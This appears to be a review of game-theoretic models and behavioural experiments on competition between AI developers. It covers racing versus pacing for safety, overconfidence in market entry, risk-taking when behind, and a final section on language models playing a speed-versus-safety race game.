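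Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by 6 per cent, and a firm that paces itself to do safety research moves at half that speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 4 per cent a year if both race and by 2 per cent if both pace. Because racing together adds two percentage points of growth, both firms prefer it if it adds an annual risk of disaster below 2 per cent, and no agreement to pace would last.

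A firm whose rival will race regardless would give up five points of its own growth by slowing to half speed, so it keeps racing unless the annual risk is above 5 per cent. Between 2 and 5 per cent, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if its rival will not respond. Above 5 per cent, permanent racing is no longer stable, since even a firm whose rival will keep racing would gain by slowing down for a while.

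In general, if full speed raises a firm's profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed, the two thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety research lowers both. In the example, they would be 1 per cent and 2.5 per cent if safety research moved at three-quarters of full speed. These thresholds reflect only what the firms stand to lose, so a race that is rational for them can still be far too dangerous for everyone else. Firms that start well ahead of safety research may also keep racing at risks that would have led them to pace if they had started from a safer point.

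### Hidden capabilities and ignored responses

Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their most advanced models. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and keep that lead afterwards. The lag matters only at intermediate levels of risk. When risk is lower, firms race even without a lag, and when it is higher, they can pace however long the lag is.

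How much the lag matters depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. In the example above, with profits a year away worth about 10 per cent less than profits today, an annual risk of 2.1 per cent allows pacing only if the lag is five months or less. At 2.5 per cent, pacing is possible with a lag of up to just over two years. A few months of secrecy would therefore break an informal agreement only if the firms were already close to preferring a race. One of several proposals for slowing development, having outside evaluators work inside a company, could shorten the lag.

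The same formula covers a firm that sees its rival but assumes the rival will not react. Such a firm behaves as if the lag were infinite, so in the example it abandons pacing at any risk below 5 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Overlooking how rivals will respond may therefore lead a developer to start a race it would rather have avoided, whereas overlooking how many rivals it has makes it feel less pressure to hurry.

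### Believing one's own system is the safer one

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The first developer to deploy it wins a prize V after paying a cost I, and the second gets nothing. The system is safe with probability π. If it is not, both developers suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are

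first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same for both, so the advantage of going first is πV − I, however large D is. Suppose deployment costs 60 and the system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. A developer would rather go first than second once the prize exceeds 100. But if a disaster would cost it 200, it can expect to gain from deployment only if the prize exceeds 233. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where developers deploy even though they expect to lose.

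The disaster term no longer cancels if a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Its advantage from going first then grows by D × (π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>), which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example, if the developer thinks its rival's system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, the premium is 20 and the developer will deploy for any prize above 67. If the loss from a disaster were 600, the premium would be 60, and the developer would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. In this "Saviour's Trap", the developers most worried about disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

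If two developers each believe their own system is the safer one, at least one of them is overplacing itself, on safety rather than skill. A developer could also rank the systems correctly but exaggerate the difference, which would inflate the premium in the same way.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, its rival deploys immediately at the same level of safety, so the disaster term cancels. If the rival also waited, both would have more time for safety research and π would rise. Tan argues that mutual waiting is unrealistic once a race is under way, and contrasts the result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose at the outset whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

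Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that developers may race even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

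This complicates one way of detecting overplacement, which is to look for developers that join a race even though they expect it to leave the average participant worse off. Such a developer may think it is better than the rest, but it may instead expect to suffer just as much if it stays out.

### Which conclusions survive a change of model

The models differ most in what the winner gets and in whether developers can respond to one another.

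| Model | Developers | What they compete for | Can they respond to one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Two or more | A single win for the highest score | No, each chooses its safety once |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two | A single win, partly decided by luck | No, each chooses its safety once |
| Choi and colleagues | Two | A larger market share for an early release | A firm that waits can learn from an early release |
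| Tan | Two | Nearly everything for the first to deploy | Only by deploying first |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing model | Two | Profits that depend on both firms' capabilities | Yes, at any time |

In all of these models, developers can take more risk than they would jointly choose, even if they make no mistakes about their rivals. This is the most robust result, and it means that haste alone is not evidence of competitor neglect.

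The claim that more developers mean more danger has narrower support. Most of the models have only two developers, so the claim rests mainly on Armstrong and colleagues, who found an exception to it, and on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare fields of developers that share a fixed pool of resources, so their comparison does not show how risk would change if new developers brought in money and computing power that would not otherwise have gone into AI.

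Whether information about a rival is dangerous depends on what it is about and whether anyone can act on it. In the first two models, learning that a rival is close can lead a developer to cut safety. In the pacing model, both firms benefit from learning quickly that the other has sped up or slowed down, because each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues' model could not show this benefit because its teams choose only once, so their result is a weak argument for secrecy between companies that compete for years.

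The models also differ on whether a worse disaster would restrain developers. A worse disaster has no effect on Tan's race to deploy first, and it makes things worse if developers distrust one another's safety. In the pacing model, a higher risk makes restraint easier to sustain, and stronger rivalry can also help. If full speed lowered a rival's profits by 8 per cent a year instead of 6, racing together would be less profitable, and the annual risk needed to sustain pacing would fall from 2 per cent to 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, greater enmity always raises the risk or leaves it at zero.

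Overestimating rivals is more consistently harmful than underestimating them. It makes a leader cut safety unnecessarily, makes two teams behave as recklessly as five, and can stop rational firms from trusting each other enough to slow down. Underestimating rivals can lower the risk, raise it or start a race, depending on whether a developer misjudges their number, capability or response.

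## Experiments on the decision to enter a market

Race models can show the effects of mistaken beliefs about rivals, but not whether people hold such beliefs. Experimenters have tested for them since the 1980s by paying volunteers to play small games in which entering a market is profitable only if few enough others enter. Players usually forecast the number of entrants well. They are less reliable at judging how they compare with those entrants, and the size and direction of that error depend on the task.

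### Counting rivals

Suppose 15 people decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to enter a market with room for eight. Anyone who stays out receives $1. Each entrant receives $1, plus 20 cents for every unfilled place or minus 20 cents for every entrant beyond eight. If six people enter, each earns $1.40, and if nine enter, each earns 80 cents. If seven or eight enter, nobody could have earned more by choosing differently.

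Daniel Kahneman ran the first market entry games in 1988 and found that the number of entrants was very close to the number theory predicted, although the players had no way to coordinate. In later versions, including several by the psychologist Amnon Rapoport, slightly more people entered than predicted when the predicted number was low, and slightly fewer when it was high. These players did not seriously misjudge how many others would enter.

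Entry is less orderly in more complicated games. In *Innovation, Entry into Multiple Markets and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Pogrebna and Schade (2009) let players enter several markets at once, and most rounds had too many entrants. In *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, Fischbacher and Thöni (2007) studied a market where relative performance decides who wins. Such markets tend to attract too many entrants even in theory.

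The plain game cannot reveal overplacement. All entrants earn the same amount, so people have no reason to enter just because they think they are better than the rest.

### Betting on skill

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo made entrants' payoffs depend on skill. They ran eight sessions with about 14 players in each. Every player started each round with $10, and the experimenters announced a capacity of two, four, six or eight entrants. The best-ranked entrants, up to that capacity, shared $50, and higher ranks received more. With a capacity of four, for example, the top four entrants gained $20, $15, $10 and $5. Every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out kept their $10.

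In 12 rounds, a random draw determined the players' ranks. In another 12, a test determined them. The test was a set of puzzles in two sessions and a quiz on sports and current events in the other six sessions. Players made all their decisions before taking the test and did not learn their ranks until the end. They also forecast the number of entrants in each round and earned money for correct forecasts.

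Each entrant beyond capacity reduces the entrants' combined profit by $10, so they break even as a group when five more players enter than the capacity. Every player faced both kinds of round, so their choices in the chance rounds show how willing they were to gamble, and any additional entry in the skill rounds must have another cause.

The entrants' combined profit, which the researchers called industry profit, averaged $16.87 in the chance rounds and −$1.56 in the skill rounds. The difference amounts to nearly two more entrants per round in the skill rounds. Players who care only about their average winnings should keep entering until almost no profit is left, so a combined loss of $1.56 is unremarkable. By that standard, the chance rounds were unusual in having too few entrants.

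The losses were much larger among people who had volunteered because they expected to do well. For four of the sessions, the researchers told potential recruits that pay would depend on knowledge of sports and current events, and that very good players might earn a lot. Industry profit in these sessions averaged $13.96 in the chance rounds and −$13.13 in the skill rounds. Camerer and Lovallo attributed the larger losses to reference group neglect, meaning that the volunteers did not fully consider that the invitation would also attract other people who were good at trivia.

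Miscounting explains little of the loss. Forecasts in the skill rounds were only 0.5 entrants too low on average, which is worth about $5 of industry profit. Camerer and Lovallo also used each forecast to work out what a player expected the average entrant to earn. If F is the forecast number of entrants and c is the capacity, that amount is

(50 − 10 × (F − c)) / F.

A player who forecast ten entrants for a capacity of four therefore expected the average entrant to lose $1. Players often entered the skill rounds expecting to make money themselves while the other entrants lost money on average. This pattern suggests overplacement rather than a failure to anticipate competitors.

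### A replication without the effect

All but two of Camerer and Lovallo's sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women, using mazes in place of the puzzles. They ran a second version in the Czech Republic with 56 men and 56 women, who added up numbers instead of answering trivia questions. They paid the original prize amounts in New Zealand dollars in the first version and ten times those amounts in koruna in the second.

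| Average industry profit per round | Ranks by chance | Ranks by skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary recruits | $19.79 | $10.83 | $8.96 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, self-selected | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $27.09 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand, ordinary recruits | $25.21 | $23.75 | $1.46 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand, self-selected | $33.33 | $28.54 | $4.79 |
| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic, ordinary recruits | 260 koruna | 210 koruna | 50 koruna |
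| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic, self-selected | 210 koruna | 204 koruna | 6 koruna |

Neither version produced a statistically significant gap between chance and skill rounds across all eight sessions. The six New Zealand sessions that used the quiz came closest, with a p-value of 0.084. Small samples alone do not explain the failure to reproduce Camerer and Lovallo's result. If the rounds are independent, the New Zealand figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of about −$2 to $8, compared with $18 in the original experiment. Rounds played by the same people are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

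Self-selection did not significantly widen the gap in either version. In New Zealand it significantly reduced entry, from 44 per cent of decisions among ordinary recruits to 38 per cent among self-selected players.

The presence of women does not adequately explain the difference. If overconfident men had driven the original result, the men in the new experiments should have responded more strongly than the women when skill replaced chance, but they did not respond significantly more strongly. Women did account for the lower entry in the self-selected sessions in New Zealand, where they entered in 27 per cent of their decisions, compared with 43 per cent in the ordinary sessions. Danková and Servátka suggest that these women correctly expected to do worse than the men on a sports quiz. But the regression shows that the women also entered less often in the chance rounds, where the quiz did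 not affect their winnings.

The new experiments also took place in a different country, about two decades after the original, and recruited players differently. The researchers acknowledge that small changes in procedure can matter in games like these. The volunteers' relative skill is especially important for reference group neglect. In the new self-selected sessions, volunteers scored no better than ordinary recruits on either the quiz or the addition task, so they did not face stronger competition that they could have neglected. Camerer and Lovallo did not report their players' scores, so their paper does not show whether their volunteers were any better.

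The replication therefore casts serious doubt on the idea that people generally enter too readily when skill decides who wins. It is a weaker test of whether experts forget that their rivals are experts too. The studies agree that players' average forecasts of the number of entrants were close to the actual averages. Players forecast 6.23 entrants in the New Zealand skill rounds, where 6.26 entered, and 7.31 in the Czech rounds, where 7.53 entered.

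However, players made these forecasts knowing the market's capacity and roughly how many people might enter, and they learned after each round how many had. A company deciding whether to train frontier models has to guess all three. The experiments show that people can predict how many rivals will enter when they have this information, which is not strong evidence that AI developers have predicted theirs correctly.

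### Easy contests attract too many people

Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, varied the difficulty of the test in a game based on Camerer and Lovallo's and found excess entry when the test was easy but not when it was hard.

Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, divided 160 participants into groups of 40 and let them choose between an easy contest and a hard one. Everyone took two ten-question quizzes, one easy and one hard, and chose which score to compete with. Each contest had a single prize, awarded by lottery. The lowest-ranked entrant received one ticket, the next two, and so on. For half the participants, the easy contest offered $45 and the hard one $90. For the other half, the prizes were reversed.

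If people had cared only about expected winnings, about two-thirds would have chosen the quiz with the larger prize, whether it was easy or hard. Instead, 70 per cent chose the easy quiz when it had the larger prize and 64 per cent chose it when it had the smaller one. Of the 160 people, 107 competed on the easy quiz, where an entry was worth $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 on the hard quiz. Of those 107, 74 would have done better by switching.

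Participants largely foresaw the crowding. They expected 59 per cent of people to choose the easy contest, and 67 per cent did. They underestimated their scores on the easy quiz, guessing an average of 5.9 correct answers when the true average was 7.0. On the hard quiz they guessed 4.6 and scored 3.6, so they overestimated. If overestimation had driven their choices, they should have crowded into the hard contest.

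People's beliefs about their relative standing explain their choices better. Those who chose the easy contest put themselves about 0.3 points above the average on the easy quiz and 0.4 points below it on the hard one. Moore and Healy's model predicts this pattern, because people who find a quiz surprisingly hard lower their estimates of their own scores more than their estimates of everyone else's. Although each person reasons sensibly, their combined choices leave the hard contest half empty.

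### Confident people in difficult fields

This result seems at odds with the confidence of people who start companies in very difficult fields. Cain and colleagues explain it by self-selection. Most people think they are below average at a hard task and stay away, so a hard field consists mainly of the few who think they are above average. Some of those few are right, and others overestimate their own performance. Selecting people by their confidence therefore tends to select overconfident people as well.

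In a hard field, self-selection raises entrants' opinion of themselves while the difficulty of the task lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out. They roughly did in this experiment. The 53 people who chose the hard contest thought they had beaten the average of all 160 participants by about half a point, and they had actually beaten it by 0.6 points.

But the entrants were competing only against one another, and the average entrant could not be ahead of the entrants as a group. Anyone who assumed that a half-point lead over all participants was also a half-point lead over the other entrants was showing reference group neglect. The experiment cannot show how many made this mistake, because participants compared themselves with all the others, not with those who had chosen the same contest.

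### Thinking about the competition

*What Competition?* (2007) gives some support for the idea that people enter crowded contests because they do not think about their rivals. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma studied company founders, professionals who had considered founding a company but had not, and players in an entry experiment. All three groups decided mainly by judging their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. If this explanation is right, reminding people of their rivals should help.

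Cain and colleagues tested the remedy in a second experiment with another 160 people. Half had to estimate the other participants' scores and choices before making their own choice, and the rest made the same estimates afterwards. The easy contest attracted 65 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of the second, so the exercise made no difference. Participants could also decline both contests in return for a 10 per cent chance of $15, but only 15 per cent did, and the easy contest remained as popular as before.

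In the first experiment, people who mentioned how much competition they expected when explaining their choice had picked the better contest 72 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for everyone else. Those who mentioned competition may have been better at such problems. The researchers conclude that people go wrong mainly by reasoning incorrectly about their competitors, rather than by ignoring them.

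Moore and Small (2007) found that people make smaller errors in comparing themselves with others when they receive accurate information about how the others performed. A company that wants to avoid a crowded market may therefore gain more from measuring its rivals' products than from discussing them in meetings.

### Rational people who think they are above average

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in 2011 that most people in a group can rate themselves above average without overplacing themselves. Psychologists had long taken such ratings as proof of overplacement. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives an example with three equally common types of driver. In any year, bad drivers have an 80 per cent chance of an accident, medium drivers 40 per cent and good drivers none. Nobody knows their own type at the start.

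After a year, 60 per cent of drivers have had no accident. By Bayes's rule, each of them has a five-in-nine chance of being a good driver, three-in-nine of being medium and one-in-nine of being bad. So 60 per cent of drivers correctly believe that they are probably in the top third. None of them has made a mistake, even though about four in nine of them are not in the top third.

There is a limit to how much confidence this can excuse. Suppose a share x of a population believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top y. Those beliefs can all be rational only if

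q × x ≤ y.

In a survey by Ola Svenson, 82.5 per cent of American drivers placed themselves in the top 30 per cent. If each of them meant that this was at least 50 per cent likely, about 41 per cent of all the drivers or more would have to be in the top 30 per cent for those estimates to be right on average, so some of them must have overestimated their chances. If they meant only that the top 30 per cent was their best single guess, this calculation does not apply.

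Benoît and colleagues ran experiments that avoid this ambiguity by making people bet. In the first, 129 people chose between a lottery and a prize for doing well on an easy quiz. When the choice was between a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of winning and a prize for finishing in the top 30 per cent, 52 per cent bet on themselves. Up to 60 per cent could rationally have done so. But if their beliefs had been sound, at least half of those who bet on themselves should have finished in the top 30 per cent, and only a third did.

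In the second experiment, 74 people stated their chance of finishing in the top half. Their answers should have averaged 50 per cent, or just under 52 per cent after the experimenters' rounding, but they averaged 67 per cent. The same test could be applied to ten AI developers by adding up the chances they give themselves of winning and checking whether the total is more than 100 per cent.

The errors were concentrated among middling performers. Everyone had first taken a five-question practice quiz. People who got all five right gave themselves a 71 per cent chance of reaching the top half, and 71 per cent of them did. People who got three or four right were almost as confident, at 68 or 69 per cent, but only about 40 per cent of them succeeded.

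These experiments are good evidence that overplacement is real and not just a statistical illusion, at least on easy tasks. But the stakes were small. In the second experiment, overstating one's chances by 30 percentage points cost less than 54 cents on average, so some people may have done it because they enjoyed betting on themselves. Of four other studies that Benoît and colleagues consider valid tests, two found overplacement and two did not.

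### Failure without bias

Hogarth and Karelaia make a related argument about failure rates in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*. They model entrepreneurs who have imperfect but unbiased estimates of their own skill and succeed only if their true skill is above some threshold. Some people below the threshold think they are above it, so they enter and fail. Others are above it but think they are below it, so they stay out, and nobody sees the successful companies they would have built.

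In one simulation, only people in the top 16 per cent could succeed. When estimates of skill were no better than guesses, 84 per cent of entrants failed, compared with 8 per cent when the correlation between estimated and true skill was 0.9. Even when the population as a whole was underconfident, with estimates averaging 0.9 standard deviations too low, 22 per cent of entrants failed at a correlation of 0.5.

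The same process makes entrants look overconfident. If the correlation between estimated and actual skill is 0.5, people who estimate their skill at two standard deviations above the average are, on average, only one above it. A survey of entrants would find inflated estimates even though estimates in the whole population were right on average. Frontier AI is a technological change in which nobody's past record is a good guide to how well they will do, and Hogarth and Karelaia expect the effect to be especially strong under those conditions.

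Hogarth and Karelaia also dispute Camerer and Lovallo's interpretation, arguing that higher entry in skill rounds than in chance rounds does not prove overconfidence. In a small market where failure is costly, someone who knows nothing about her own skill has good reason to stay out, while someone with a favourable but unreliable sign of it may be right to enter.

The objection is sound for the gap between the rounds, but it does not explain the losses. People in Hogarth and Karelaia's model enter only if they expect to gain after allowing for the unreliability of their estimates, so entrants make money on average no matter how many of them fail. Camerer and Lovallo's self-selected players together lost $13.13 per round, and underestimating the number of entrants accounts for only part of that loss. The players either misjudged their relative skill or were willing to pay for the chance to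 compete.

### The appeal of backing oneself

Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, tested whether people prefer bets that depend on their own ability. Sixty students in Barcelona took a general knowledge and logic test, and the 52 who chose to continue then made six choices between two gambles. One gamble had a known 50 per cent chance of winning. The other had an unknown chance that depended on the student's rank in the test, so a student who had beaten 70 per cent of the others had a 70 per cent chance of winning. A control group faced the same choices but knew only that the second gamble's odds were unknown.

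Students chose the uncertain gamble 47 per cent of the time when it depended on their own performance, and 33 per cent of the time when it did not. The choice had little to do with how much they overestimated their scores. Students who took a hard version of the test overestimated their scores by 2.4 questions, while those who took an easy version underestimated theirs by 1.8, yet both groups chose the uncertain gamble about equally often. Grieco and Hogarth concluded that feeling competent makes people seek out uncertain bets and that overconfidence plays no part.

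That conclusion is too strong, because they measured overconfidence as overestimation. Cain and colleagues later found that overplacement predicted entry but overestimation did not. The students in Barcelona judged their chance of winning the uncertain gamble to be 58 per cent on average. This happened to be correct, since the eight who had left before the gambles were mostly low scorers. Many students may therefore have chosen the uncertain gamble because they thought it was the better bet. The preference remained when Grieco and Hogarth removed the highest scorers to bring the true average down to 50 per cent, but removing them did not change what the other students believed.

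The students then learned how many questions they had answered correctly, but not how anyone else had done. Students who had taken the hard test went from choosing the uncertain gamble 3.2 times out of six to 1.7, while those who had taken the easy test went from 2.6 to 3.8. Grieco and Hogarth call this reference group neglect, because a raw score does not reveal a student's rank. Some of the reaction was reasonable, since a better-than-expected score is partly a sign of ability as well as of an easy test, and so should raise a student's estimate of her rank a little.

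If founders enter a market because they enjoy betting on themselves, it would be hard to dissuade them with information, although investors who share their losses but not their enjoyment might object.

### From students to AI founders

Most players in these experiments were students or volunteers from university mailing lists, and they gambled with small sums that the experimenters gave them. Founders of frontier AI companies differ from them in ways that could weaken or strengthen competitor neglect.

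Very few people start frontier AI developers, so the average person's judgment may not matter much. If a thousand people were in a position to start one and the ten most confident did so, those ten would probably include several who had overrated themselves, even if the thousand had no bias on average. The failure to replicate Camerer and Lovallo's result in ordinary groups is therefore only modest reassurance about AI.

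Founders are also experts who chose the field because they are good at it, so reference group neglect is a more serious possibility for them than it was for Danková and Servátka's volunteers, who were no better than anyone else. It is less clear how expertise itself affects overconfidence, and Danková and Servátka cite studies showing effects in both directions.

AI developers have information that should make them more accurate. They can test a rival's released model, which is much closer to the accurate feedback that Moore and Small found helpful than to a vague impression of 39 strangers. Cain and colleagues note that people also make smaller errors when they compare themselves with a specific competitor instead of an ill-defined group. Later entrants could also see which companies had already entered, unlike the players, who all had to decide at once.

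The difficulty of training frontier models should discourage most potential entrants, as the hard quiz did. The experiments therefore predict more crowding where the task looks easy, rather than a general rush to train frontier models. If published methods and open-weight models make it look easy to build a competitive model, more companies may conclude that they would be good at it, without allowing for how much easier it has become for everyone else.

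Experience may not correct these errors quickly. Moore and Cain gave their players full feedback over 12 rounds, and too many still entered the easy contests. Few people start that many companies, and the founder of a frontier developer may wait years to learn whether entering was profitable. Developers get feedback on their models much faster, but they see all of their own experiments, including the failures, and only the results that rivals choose to release. Cain and colleagues warn that such experience can make errors of comparison worse, because it teaches people more about themselves than about their competitors.

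## Experiments on racing when speed costs safety

People in entry games have to guess how many rivals they will face and how good those rivals are. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han removed that guesswork by pairing people in a technology race and showing each player everything the rival had done so far. Players chose between a safe step and a faster, riskier one. They seemed to respond more to their rivals than to the size of the risk, but the researchers found this only after their planned tests had failed.

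### The rules of the race

Each player runs a company, and in every round both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Unsafe also pays 1.4 units more per round than Safe, whatever the rival does. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is further ahead when the race ends wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

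A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose all earnings from it. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If the maximum is 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who finishes second gets no prize but cannot suffer a setback.

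These rules give the following average earnings, in units, for a nine-round race:

| What the player does | What the rival does | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

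When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who always play Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always play Safe, so they have no reason to agree on caution. When it is 60 or 90 per cent, both would be better off staying Safe. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never responds to it, and it adds little risk even when the maximum is 90 per cent. At that maximum, a player facing a rival who always plays Unsafe does better by deliberately finishing just behind.

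### Higher risk did not make players more careful

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, although a winner who chose it that often had a 34 per cent chance of losing everything in the 60 per cent group and a 50 per cent chance in the 90 per cent group. With about 240 players in the two groups, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not one of 15.

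To measure appetite for risk, the researchers had asked everyone to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe in the race.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The gap between it and each of the other groups was only just statistically significant and may have had other causes. The three groups played in different months, and 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The gap was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, sex, age and appetite for risk.

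### Reacting to the rival's last move

After these results, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players chose Unsafe more often when their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, an Unsafe move by the rival raises the chance of an Unsafe reply from 50 to 65 per cent for a player who is level with the rival, has just played Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option. If the player has instead just played Unsafe, the chance rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

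The effect of falling behind is much less certain, and the paper's title claims more than its data support. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind instead of level raised the chance of an Unsafe move from 50 to about 57 per cent. A player falls one step behind when the rival makes two unanswered Unsafe moves. The p-value was 0.048, and it rose to 0.113 when the regression left out players' first-round choices. After both players had chosen Unsafe, a player one step behind was estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that assumed position had the same effect in all situations, leaders were, if anything, a little more likely to play Unsafe.

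The effect of the rival's last move is more believable, partly because people often copy their opponent's previous move in other repeated games, but its size is uncertain. The statistical model the researchers chose in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, estimates a rise from only 50 to 57 per cent for a player who has just played Safe (p = 0.057). Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, refitted the main regression and got almost identical numbers. This rules out a calculation error, but it is not a replication because they used the same players' data.

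The experiment also did not control what rivals did. Players responded to everything that had happened in the race, so one Unsafe move may have followed another because of events several rounds earlier. An experimenter could settle this by having a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random. The experiment also cannot show how much Unsafe play competition causes, because every player had a rival and some may have chosen Unsafe for its higher immediate pay.

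The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han offer in support of their explanation adds little, because it best matches people's choices when its players switch strategies almost at random. Players in the model tend to copy strategies that earn more, and two of the available strategies repeat the rival's last move. With strong copying, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 per cent at the three levels of risk, whereas people played Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. Making copying very weak brings the predictions closer to what people chose. In the version that fits best, a player comparing two strategies would switch to one that earns 50 units more only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the choice were random.

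### Attention without foresight

These results differ from those of the entry games, in which people mainly misjudged how they compared with others. Players who watch one rival's every move appear to respond to those moves, which is the opposite of competitor neglect. But the race made neglect very difficult, because players could not miscount a single opponent or overrate their skill in a game where skill played no part. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how companies respond to rivals they cannot see.

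Players could still neglect a rival's response. A single Unsafe move looks very profitable to someone who assumes that the rival will keep playing Safe. If the rival responds with Unsafe and both continue that way, each can expect 27 units at the 60 per cent maximum, instead of the 59 from staying Safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, overlooking the rival's response is the error that starts an unwanted race. The researchers did not ask players to forecast their rival's next move, so those who opened with Unsafe may have overlooked the likely response, or foreseen it and gambled anyway.

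### Do competitors take more risks when they are behind?

Studies of other contests have mixed results. The most detailed evidence comes from professional weightlifters, who must announce a weight before each attempt. A heavier weight scores more but is harder to lift, so the announced weight shows how much risk an athlete has chosen, whether or not the lift succeeds. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships. Athletes in sixth place announced 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking and disappeared below 17th place. Athletes just behind the leaders took the most risk, probably because they still had a realistic chance of a medal.

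Rankings also led underperforming finance professionals to take more risk, even without a prize for the winner. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) found this in investment experiments with 657 professionals and 432 students, reported in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*. The students responded to rankings only when a prize was at stake. If frontier developers are like the professionals, public leaderboards could encourage those that are behind to take more risk, even where a higher rank brings no extra revenue.

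*Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments*, however, found no support for the idea that professional teams take more risk when they are behind. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites research in which leading mutual fund managers took more risk and those behind took less.

Competitors that are behind can also try less hard. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people race in pairs towards a patent, choosing in each round to invest nothing, a little or a lot. On a scale from 0 to 2, players invested about 1.7 on average when they were tied, 1.5 when they were ahead and 0.9 when they were behind. Those who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. But in an earlier experiment by Daniel Zizzo, which added uncertainty about how fast research would progress, leaders did not invest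 more than followers.

The findings disagree partly because the contests offered different options. Followers in Kassab and Xie's race could only spend more for predictable progress, whereas weightlifters could gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) analyses contests that offer both options and finds that when the gamble has a low average return, only the follower takes it, and only while it is close enough to catch up. An AI developer that falls behind also has several options: it can cut its spending, leave the field or release a model with less testing. The weightlifting and patent results suggest that the pressure is greatest among developers that are close together, and that one far behind is more likely to give up than to gamble.

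### Races between AI agents

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Most were small models built to be fast and cheap. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

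The models also reacted to different things. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, playing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for people, but it was a very weak predictor of GPT-5-nano's. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models repeated a few patterns.

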